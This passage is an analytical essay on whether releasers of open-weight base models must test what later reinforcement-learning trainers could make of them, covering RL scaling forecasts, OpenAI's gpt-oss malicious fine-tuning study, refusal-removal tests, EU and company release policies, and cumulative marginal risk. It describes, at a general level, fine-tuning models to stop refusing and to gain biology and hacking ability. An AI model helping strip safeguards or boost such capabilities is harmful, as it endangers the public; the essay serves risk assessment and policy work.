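Most of the evidence on dangerous fields came later. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. It also puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. A company publishing a leading base model in late 2026 should therefore expect it to reach a similar level after good post-training, unless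 its own tests show otherwise. The 2025 test results fall well short of proving that a model can help, but a releaser can be on notice without proof.

### How well developers can predict the gain

A developer can now do better than guess. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how scores rise during RL. They found that the score S after a training run of compute C follows an S-shaped curve:

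S(C) = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

S₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute needed to make half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, about the value they found for their best method, a run using twice C_mid achieves 80 percent of the possible gain, and one using four times C_mid achieves 94 percent.

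The largest test used a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems closely predicted the next 50,000. R could do the same with the first half of T's run, which in the small case would cost about $147,000 at the price DeepSeek gives for R1. In the large case, that half would take 5×10^24 FLOP, more than all of V3-Base's pretraining but under 2 percent of the compute R used for its own base.

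The forecast holds only for the training method R used. Khatri and colleagues found that different methods have different ceilings. With one common method, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs differed by only about 0.02. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones. T might use a better method than R tried, perhaps one invented a year after release, so R should treat its forecast as a lower bound.

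Even before running any RL, R may be able to learn something about how well a model would perform after it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models of up to 1 billion parameters on human chess games and then applied RL on chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, strongly predicted its puzzle score after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for short RL runs and 0.99 for long ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster. The pattern did not hold on easy puzzles, where strong models were already close to the maximum score.

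Every developer records pretraining loss, so this warning would require no extra measurement if it held for large language models. So far Shen and colleagues have only early evidence of that, from one model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text. Their chess results also suggest that 5 percent is not much RL. With total compute fixed, the best split used about 20 to 28 percent of it for RL, depending on model size. If anything similar applies to language models, R would be unwise to treat a gain like R1's as the most that T could achieve.

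Predictions over a much longer range exist only for games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind paper, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used small runs in two video-game environments to predict results at 10 and 100 times the compute. The predictions worked when they measured performance by ranking the trained players against one another, as chess ratings do, but not when they used the average game score. In one game, the best model size also did not grow steadily with compute. They argue from this that some environments will not have scaling laws. A releaser can't assume that scores on tests of dangerous abilities will rise as smoothly as scores in mathematics.

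In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued training to nearly twice the compute. The curves' predictions held up well for mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

### From mathematics to biology and computer attacks

A releaser could object that gains in mathematics, code and puzzles are in the wrong subjects. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs knowledge of organisms, equipment and laboratory technique, and a better score in a school mathematics competition is weak evidence of whether a model can help with those.

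The evidence supports much of this. Cheng and colleagues trained the Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not its performance in every subject. A Qwen model trained to imitate a larger model's mathematics solutions did better on a set of graduate-level science questions than the versions trained by RL.

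Cheng and colleagues explain this by the strategies a model uses. RL on mathematics makes some strategies more common and others rarer. That improves performance in another subject if the favoured strategies work there, and harms it if RL has suppressed strategies required there. They compared answers to 240 questions before and after RL, and the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. None of their tests covered weapons or cyberattacks, so R can't infer from a gain in mathematics how much more dangerous T's model will be.

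But T can train on the dangerous subject directly instead of relying on transfer. The objection is therefore weak for computer attacks. Direct training is easiest there, because a program can check whether an attempt to break into a test machine has worked. Coding is also a large part of the skill, so a model that gets better at coding already gets better at attacks.

It is stronger for biology. A program can mark multiple-choice questions but can't tell whether a laboratory procedure would work, and if a model does the grading, the model being trained can exploit its mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suggested in 2023, however, that someone could train a model to judge instructions for biological experiments. They also cited a team that had connected an AI system to robotic equipment for making chemicals. T could instead train its model to imitate a stronger one. So R can foresee that T's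 model might become more useful for biological harm, and the caution that three developers showed in 2025 makes that hard to dismiss. But R can't foresee how much more useful it would become without testing for it.

### If everything is foreseeable

By late 2026, any releaser knows that people will apply RL to its model, and that the resulting gains may be large and may extend to a dangerous field. It might object that foreseeability then no longer limits its responsibility, and that it would have to answer for every crime involving a model derived from its own. The publisher of a chemistry textbook can also foresee misuse, and nobody thinks it should be liable for bombs that readers make.

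The complaint is unfair because foreseeability alone isn't enough for liability. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. The club knew this could happen, since balls had reached the road a few times over some thirty years, but it won because the chance of hitting anyone was so small. The defendant lost in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967), a second case about the fire in Sydney Harbour. On different evidence from the first case, the Privy Council found that the ship's engineer should have seen a small risk of fire. Stopping the spill would have been easy and had no disadvantages, so even a small risk was enough for liability.

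American courts often express the same idea as a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A person is careless if they skip a precaution whose cost B is less than P × L, the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. (This B has nothing to do with the one in the curve above.)

With invented figures, suppose that U would cause $1 billion of damage, and that testing has a one in ten chance of leading R to prevent it. In the small case, a trial RL run costs $147,000. It is worth doing if the probability of the harm is above

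147,000 / (0.1 × 1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.0015

or about 1 in 680. Now suppose that withholding the model would certainly prevent the harm, but would cost researchers and businesses $50 million in lost benefits. That is worth doing only if the probability is above 1 in 20. The same foreseeable harm can therefore oblige R to run a test without obliging it to keep the model back.

In the large case, a trial on half of T's scale might cost $20 million. If the loss is still $1 billion, the trial is worth its cost only if R thinks the harm is at least 20 percent likely. But a base model that strong could enable much worse harm, and for a loss of $20 billion the threshold falls to 1 percent. R could also run a much shorter, cheaper trial if the curves turn out to hold over longer ranges than anyone has yet shown for language models.

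Nobody can put reliable numbers on these probabilities, so the formula won't settle a real case, but it does help distinguish the releases. In September 2024 Alibaba had little reason to expect a large gain, and no published run like R1's to copy in a test. A releaser in late 2026 has much more reason to worry and can find out more for less money, so it would find it harder to defend not testing.

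## Testing a base model for what others could make of it

Most safety tests examine the model that a developer is about to release. With a base model, they can miss much of the danger, because the model may fail at a task that it would do well after someone else trained it for a few weeks. R can learn more by doing some of that training itself. In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer trains a private copy of its model on dangerous tasks before release to see how capable others could make it.

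Two careful developers could still run very different tests under that description. A duty to assess would need to settle at least four points:

- What to train. If R publishes both a base model and a chat model, T will pick whichever suits it better, so R needs to test both or have a good reason for choosing one. The training should cover the fields where misuse could do most harm, chiefly biology and computer attacks.
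- Which later trainer to imitate. A hobbyist with one rented machine can do much less than a company with its own RL software and specialist staff.
- How much that trainer can spend. Without a limit the test means little, since someone with unlimited money could ignore R's weights and train a new model.
- Which decision has to wait for the result. For open weights this is publication, because R can't undo it.

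### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published a detailed test of this kind when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call "malicious fine-tuning". They left out AI self-improvement, the third field in which OpenAI tracks severe risks, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level there and that a little more training wouldn't bring it much closer.

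The attacker they imagined understands machine learning, has good RL software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and can collect specialist data, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget covers T in the small case but not in the large one.

Wallace and colleagues first used a short stage of RL that rewarded the model for complying. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and with some adjustment it kept its general abilities. They then used RL to try to add ability in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained the model on specialist questions while it had access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises where the player has to find a hidden string of text in a practice system.

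They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The comparison with o3 matters because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" who want to make a known biological threat. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse.

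The fine-tuned gpt-oss did as follows in biology:

| Test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
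| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20 percent. On finding mistakes in protocols, the fine-tuned model scored below the experts' 54 percent, although OpenAI had created training data specifically for that weakness. Wallace and colleagues say that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, and much less from new ability in the subject.

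Cybersecurity training achieved very little. After the model practised on 264 challenges, its score on a separate professional-level set rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, where an attacker has to carry out a series of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The usual failures were general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early.

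Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repeated attempts could take an attacker. They adapted the pass@k formula to allow for attempts that tend to fail for the same reasons:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower α means each extra attempt helps less. The fitted curve implied the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts while searching a private copy of software for weaknesses, but someone who failed hundreds of times on a live system would probably attract attention.

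OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them, and this contributed to the company's decision to release it. The comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training and so underestimated what an attacker could make of them.

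The study's main weakness as an example for base models is that it started from gpt-oss, which had already been through extensive RL on a broad range of tasks, and Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change from more RL. R's base model has had none, and V3-Base improved enormously in mathematics when DeepSeek first applied RL to it. The small gains on gpt-oss are therefore no reason to expect small gains on a base model, even with the same method and budget.

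The cybersecurity result is also out of date. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models of mid-2025 were well below expert hackers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Open-weight models are close behind closed ones, so a company releasing an open-weight model in late 2026 can't rely on a finding that gpt-oss scored zero.

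### Removing refusals from Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test. The company ran its own evaluations, including tests of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. It gave four outside organisations early access, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in those fields, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests.

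The compliant versions gave no new help with the dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, but it gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the models came to a level that would have changed the decision to release it.

The company says it fine-tuned the models "to elicit worst-case capabilities", but it trained them to comply and reports no training to make them better at biology or hacking. The study therefore mainly tested safeguard removal. That is still worth testing because, as Casper and colleagues argue, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

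If R copied this test on a base model, it would learn very little. The base has few refusals to remove, so the fine-tuned version would score much like the released one. The large gains come from a later trainer's reasoning RL, which the test leaves out. Thinking Machines was well placed to go further because its Tinker service lets customers train models with their own data and methods.

### Assessing a range of later versions

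*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It comes from two Chinese organisations: Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. It recommends judging an open-weight model by what "a downstream well-resourced actor can extract from it through fine-tuning", and it treats testing under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before release.

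Their framework distinguishes four kinds of people who might use the weights. Ordinary users run the model as released, perhaps with a published trick for getting around refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build tools around it. Well-resourced actors have money, private data and expertise comparable to the developer's. Tse and colleagues point out that these groups depend on one another, since ordinary users can download a modified model once a strong team publishes it.

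T and U have this relationship, and it affects which trainer R should imitate. OpenAI imagined a malicious trainer with several million dollars. But T may be a respectable company that wants a better model for chemistry or software testing and has much more money than any criminal group. U then benefits from T's whole budget for free. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning for legitimate science or security work can produce dangerous ability as a by-product. R should therefore plan for the best-funded trainer likely to publish its results, whatever that trainer's intentions.

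Tse and colleagues also want developers to consider a range of versions. Besides fine-tuning a model, someone can merge it with another, compress it, edit its weights directly or use its answers to train a different model. No developer could test every combination, but R could test a few that differ in important ways, such as one trained by RL, one trained on a stronger model's answers and one given better tools.

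A test result can also go out of date. Under the framework, developers retest the affected parts after a material change in the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. This mostly helps with new versions that R makes. If someone else invents a better RL method after release, R can run it on the old base and warn people about the result, but can't withdraw the weights. The framework also suggests monitoring modified versions on public websites, which would let R test what T has made and use the findings for its next release.

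The framework has a gap for base models. It covers only models near the frontier in risky fields, and allows simplified evaluation for releases well below it. A base model may score well below the frontier on single attempts but reach it after RL. If R uses the base model's raw scores to decide how thoroughly to test it, R may skip the test that would have shown the problem. Tse and colleagues' own principle of judging what others could extract implies that R should instead use an estimate of the enhanced model's level.

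Few developers do anything like this. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Of the numbered evaluation practices they proposed for open weights, one family met all of practices 1 to 4, and most met none of those four. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes tests of harm under malicious fine-tuning as uncommon. So a court or regulator that judged R by what other developers normally do would expect very little of it.

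### What European law already requires

The EU's AI Act gives open-source models only a narrow exemption. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and meets certain other conditions, doesn't have to prepare the documentation that regulators and companies building on the model could otherwise request. The exemption doesn't apply to a model with systemic risk. In the large case, R's base is far above the compute threshold, so R must still evaluate it even if it publishes the weights. In the small case, the base is below the threshold, and the evaluation duties apply only if the European Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

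Developers of models with systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by following the *Code of Practice* (2025) from the AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories promise to use testing methods, such as fine-tuning, that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". The code defines "model elicitation" as work to "systematically enhance a model's capabilities" to measure the full range it can likely attain. This definition covers more than bringing out what a model can already do, and could include a good deal of RL.

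Signatories must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenarios they are assessing. That wording fits a criminal who does the training better than it fits the two worked cases, where U misuses the model and T may be honest. R could argue that it only had to match U's capabilities. But the code also requires a safety margin that allows for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", which naturally describes what T does. R would have trouble justifying a margin without some idea of how large T's improvement might be.

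The code's requirements for model evaluations also don't specify what budget to assume for someone misusing the model. For theft of model weights, the code describes one kind of attacker in detail, with roughly the abilities of ten cybersecurity professionals, several months and up to €1 million. The developer writes the scenarios, so in practice it has a lot of influence over how strong an attacker it must imitate.

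The code lets a developer skip independent outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on suitable benchmarks, and the developer must see no other reason to expect more risk. Scores alone are a poor guide to how well a base model will respond to later training. In the Countdown experiment, Qwen gained far more than Llama from identical RL. The code partly addresses this by denying the exemption to a developer that knows of a difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk.

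A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must finish the full assessment before putting the model on the market. It also runs lighter tests during development. Those earlier tests are useful to R because it can still respond to a bad result by changing the training data, which is much harder once the base model is complete.

American guidance on this is also voluntary. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1).

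### What the test would cost in the small case

Suppose R spends 5 percent of its base model's training budget on a trial RL run. For V3-Base, that would be 139,000 GPU-hours, or $278,000 at $2 an hour. Using 5 percent of the base's training FLOP instead would cost more, because RL uses chips inefficiently. The run would cost roughly $480,000 if the chips ran at 20 percent of their peak speed, and $1.9 million at 5 percent.

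With 512 chips, these runs take from about 11 days to about 11 weeks. The EU code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, so a short run would fit into an ordinary testing period, but a long one would delay the release.

One run probably isn't enough. OpenAI trained separately for biology and cybersecurity, and RL methods differ in how much capability they can ultimately add, so R should try at least two in each field. These four runs would cost between $1.1 million and $7.6 million. The upper figure exceeds the $5.6 million R paid to train the base model.

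R can save money by checking first where RL is likely to work. It could give the base 1,000 test tasks with 256 attempts at each. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the arithmetic comes to

2 × 37 billion × 10,000 × 256,000 ≈ 1.9×10^20 FLOP

This is about 0.1 percent of T's training in the small case, and it costs only about $2,000 even at 5 percent of the chips' peak speed. R should pay for a proper trial on the kinds of task where the base model sometimes succeeds, and could leave the kinds where it always fails until last.

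Those failures wouldn't prove that the field is safe, because T could begin by training on a stronger model's answers, or add knowledge that R had left out of pretraining. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues say that putting such documents back, which they didn't try, might have increased the model's abilities further than RL alone.

An RL trial would miss other things too. OpenAI gave its model fairly basic tools, although earlier research had found that models do better with software that tracks progress and divides work among several copies of the model. Most of its biology tests were harmless substitutes for the real task, and its hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. R would have the same limits.

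### Small releasers

The computing for such a trial may cost less than a university group or start-up might expect, because a trial that uses a fixed percentage of the training compute costs less for a smaller model. For a base model trained with 10^22 FLOP, a 5 percent trial takes 5×10^20 FLOP, which costs less than $6,000 even if the chips run at 5 percent of their peak speed.

The amount of specialist work doesn't decrease in the same way. For its new troubleshooting test, OpenAI had experts write up more than 100 laboratory protocols, kept 52, and asked 12 PhD biologists to take the test for comparison. A small developer can't repeat that for each release. It could use shared tests if a public body or a group of developers paid for them and kept the questions private.

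Under the European legal principle of proportionality, a regulator shouldn't impose a heavy burden where a lighter one would achieve the same purpose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore document how informative and how burdensome each evaluation is, so that regulators can identify the lighter of two equally effective ones. For R, the lighter test with many attempts is a good candidate for a first stage. It can't replace the RL trial when its results are worrying, because the two measure different things.

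The relief should depend on what the model could become, since a company's size doesn't determine how dangerous its model is. The EU code largely follows this approach. Smaller signatories can put less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but they still have to evaluate their models. If a cheap test suggests that a small R's model is dangerous and R can't afford a proper test, it can look for a partner with more money or delay publishing the weights.

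### What a low score can prove

A more fundamental objection is that no test can show the most that others could achieve. *The Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that researchers still don't know how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. If R trains its model to solve 40 percent of a set of tasks, it has shown that someone can reach at least 40 percent, but a better trainer might reach 70. Simulated tampering therefore gives only a lower bound, although Tse and colleagues write that it gives "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary testing.

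A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. R learns nearly everything it needs to know from a high score, because a comparable T can probably reach whatever R reached with its budget. A low score shows only that one team, with a certain amount of money and certain methods, didn't get any further. It supports a statement like "we spent $500,000 on two RL methods and the model stayed below expert level", but not "this model can't help anyone make a weapon".

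Some low scores are better evidence than others. If scores from several methods level off at about the same point well before the budget runs out, R has some reason to think that more of the same training won't add much. But if the score is still rising when the budget runs out, R has mainly learned that the budget was too small. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the final score alone, so a duty to assess should require developers to disclose how the score changed during training.

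R can then add a safety buffer, as Davidson and colleagues proposed, to cover the trainers and methods it couldn't imitate. Without a trial, R would have to guess the whole gain, and for a base model in a dangerous field that guess could be very wrong.

### Publishing the results

The last objection is that these tests could help the people they are meant to guard against. A criminal might learn from a detailed report how to train a dangerous model, or use just a table of scores to choose a base model.

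Wallace and colleagues considered the first of these risks. They described their methods only in general terms, did not release the fine-tuned weights, and judged that openness about the process was worth the remaining risk. Readers can still see from their paper which models they compared and where gpt-oss did well or badly. Thinking Machines disclosed much less, so readers know what it concluded but can't check whether the results justify that conclusion.

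Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the full report, including test results, how the developer ran the tests and samples of the model's answers. The public gets a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and the developer can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards. R could treat an RL trial the same way. It would publish the budget, the fields tested and whether the model crossed a stated level, and give the training data and detailed scores only to the regulator. That would make it harder for a criminal to choose a base model, but independent researchers would have to rely on the regulator to spot a weak test.

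The trained copy is probably a bigger hazard than the report. To run the test properly, R has to make the model it is worried about, and anyone who stole it would not need T. The EU code requires signatories to protect a model's parameters until they publish or securely delete them, unless a more capable model is already available to download. R should keep the trained copy at least as secure as its most valuable unreleased model, and delete it once the regulator and any outside testers have finished with it.

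## The decision to release: marginal risk and company policies

After R has seen what a later trainer could make of its base model, it must decide whether to publish the weights. A worrying test result alone doesn't settle this, because withholding the model may protect nobody if U could already download another that is just as dangerous. Developers have defended several open releases with roughly this argument.

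### What a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They complained that studies of open models often showed a model giving dangerous information without checking whether a web search would find the same information. Under their method, an assessor names the threat, estimates the risk without open models and takes account of existing defences. The assessor must then show what risk open models add, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state any assumptions. They judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, but a good deal in the making of fake sexual images of real people.

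For R, the quantity to estimate is

marginal risk = expected harm if R publishes − expected harm if R does not publish

The usual argument for publishing then runs like this:

1. People can already download models comparable to R's.
2. Someone who wants to misuse R's model could use one of those instead.
3. Withholding R's model would therefore prevent very little harm.
4. Publishing it would help researchers, businesses and people defending computer systems.
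5. So R should publish it.

This argument can be very persuasive in the small case. If R's new base is about as good as V3-Base, T could get the same result from DeepSeek's weights, and U could skip T altogether by downloading R1. The argument fails if R has used the same 3.3×10^24 FLOP much better than DeepSeek did two years earlier, and we can't tell that from the compute figure. In the large case, R has used about 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3-Base, and there may be no comparable open model.

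Models should count as comparable only if they perform similarly after the same later training. Starting scores alone would not have predicted how much more Qwen gained than Llama in the Countdown experiment. It is a worse mistake to compare a base model's raw score with those of finished reasoning models and conclude that releasing it adds no risk. OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss erred toward overstating the added risk, because only gpt-oss got extra training.

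The comparison should also be with models that U could actually use. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis gave it the highest score of any open-weight model on its cybersecurity benchmarks. Moonshot pointed out that the model had not advanced AI's overall cybersecurity capabilities, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 3 percentage points higher on an important benchmark. But Mythos 5 is closed, and a criminal who can't get past Anthropic's controls gains a great deal from a slightly weaker model without them.

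### Five small steps

Even a correct measurement of marginal risk can mislead when releases follow one another. Suppose U has a ten-step plan that works only if the model gets every step right, and U can't check the steps as it goes. Before the first release, the best model U can download gets each step right half the time. Five companies then release one model each, every one 5 percentage points more reliable per step than the one before.

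| Best downloadable model | Success per step | Success on the whole plan | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Added by this release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first release | 50% | 0.10% | 1.0 | |
| Release 1 | 55% | 0.25% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Release 2 | 60% | 0.60% | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Release 3 | 65% | 1.35% | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| Release 4 | 70% | 2.82% | 28.2 | 14.8 |
| Release 5 | 75% | 5.63% | 56.3 | 28.1 |

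Each company can truthfully describe its model as only 5 points better than one anyone can already download. Suppose they all follow a rule that no release may raise U's chance of success by more than 3 percentage points. All five releases comply, because even the last adds only 2.8 points, but together they make success 58 times as likely.

Each release also adds more danger than the one before, even though each raises the test score by the same 5 points. Release 5 adds about 18 times as many successes as release 1 did. A developer who reports only the gap between its model and the previous best one does not disclose this increase.

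In their framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in noting that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a large one, even if each release looks acceptable on its own. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

One way to do that is to fix the baseline. If the companies measure from the situation before release 1 and keep the limit of 3 points, release 4 brings the total to 2.7 and passes, while release 5 brings it to 5.5 and fails. The fifth company will object that it is being blocked because of what the other four released. It has a point, but if the baseline moves with each release, the limit will never block anyone.

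A more serious weakness of a fixed baseline is that the rest of the world changes too. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience in their assessment, so the same model can be too dangerous to release in one year and acceptable in another. If better defences halved U's chance of success after each of the five releases, the example would end with fewer than 2 successes per 1,000 attempts instead of 56. Defences might improve that much in computer security, where companies can repair flaws quickly, but this would be much harder for attacks with a pathogen. A developer that relies on improving defences should have to show that those defences have improved.

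### Judging the releases together

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the moral side of this in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which is about mistakes people make when many of them contribute to one outcome. In one of his examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small for the victim to notice. Together, they leave the victims in severe pain. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own.

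By this reasoning, a company behind one of the five releases can't clear itself just by showing that its own step was small. But the releases differ from the torturers' case because each one also helps people, while the torturers have no good reason to press their buttons. The releases also happen one after another, and the first company may have had no idea that four more would follow. Parfit's principle applies most clearly to people who know, or have reason to believe, that enough others will act in the same way. By late 2026, a company that publishes a leading open-weight model knows how many came before it and can expect more, so it has less of an excuse than a company had in 2023.

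R's best reply is that withholding its model won't help if a rival publishes an equally capable one. Parfit also has a case for this, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person made a difference to whether he died, but they killed him together, and it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong.

This answers the moral excuse, but R is right that, in practice, a rule that binds only R will achieve almost nothing if a rival is certain to publish an equally good base model next week. That is a reason to apply the rule to every developer in R's position, and for R to seek an agreement with its rivals, but it is a poor reason to have no rule.

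R also has to be right about the rival. The rival's release may come months later, and delay has some value. In the table, release 5 adds about 28 successes per 1,000 attempts. If people make 1,000 attempts a year, holding back that level of ability for six months prevents about 14 successes. R's decision can also influence the rival. Other developers can train on the answers of R's model, and some decide how carefully to treat a new model by comparing it with the best one already available. This is now DeepSeek's policy, so a stronger release by R could make DeepSeek's next release easier to approve.

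### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers. DeepSeek assigns a model separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so a model could be in the lowest tier for biology and the highest for cyberattacks. The conditions below also draw on *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A "red line" is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable.

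| Tier | How the model compares with others | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | No special conditions |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against the red lines, strict mitigation, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
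| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Analysis against the red lines and a documented safety margin below them |

L1 turns the marginal-risk argument into a company rule. DeepSeek can release a model without the red-line analysis if a better open-weight model exists. In the small case, a base model about as good as V3-Base would easily qualify.

DeepSeek's policy is less exposed to the problem of small steps than a purely relative rule would be, because any model that matches or raises the open-weight record falls into L2 and must then pass a comparison with red lines that don't depend on other companies' models. This protection lasts only as long as DeepSeek keeps the red lines fixed. The boundary between L2 and L3, however, moves when closed models improve. A model that would have needed a documented safety margin last year may need only the L2 steps this year, even though an attacker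 could do just as much with its weights.

It isn't clear whether the tests cover the kind of training T does. Testing without guardrails removes the filters that DeepSeek runs around a model on its own service, but it doesn't change the weights. Removing the filters is sensible because people who download the weights don't have to use them. Neither TechNode nor IT之家 mentions any test after further training. If DeepSeek runs none, its policy covers what U can do with the published model but not what U can do with T's model.

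The tier also depends on which version of the model the company tests. DeepSeek has usually published a base model together with a finished version of it. If it assigns the tier by testing the finished version, the tier will reflect much of what RL can add. If another company copied the policy but tested only a raw base model against finished rivals, it would put almost every base model in L1.

DeepSeek also ranks its own models. An AI ethics committee oversees the policy, according to a Chinese news report by 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (roughly, "DeepSeek rewrites the rules: not every model can be open-sourced"). The committee has at least seven members, all DeepSeek employees, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. But DeepSeek also commissioned an outside assessment of its V4-Pro model from Concordia AI, which published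 the results in November 2026. The policy commits DeepSeek to drop a release if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

### Meta and Alibaba

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 used marginal risk to define its top risk category. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios and the company couldn't reduce that risk. Meta would keep a model in-house if it gave significant help towards such a scenario without making it possible.

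A model can't "uniquely" enable something that another downloadable model already enables. In the example of the five releases, only the release that first made the plan possible could fall into the top category, and with steps that small it is hard to say which one that was. The lower category guards better against small steps, provided that Meta measures "significant help" against what people could do without AI and not against last month's best model. Meta has since adopted a new policy, its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so the 2025 wording is useful mainly as an example of how such a test works.

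Meta has also become less open in practice. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes Meta's move from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. But the Hindustan Times reported in August 2026 that Meta had launched an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer.

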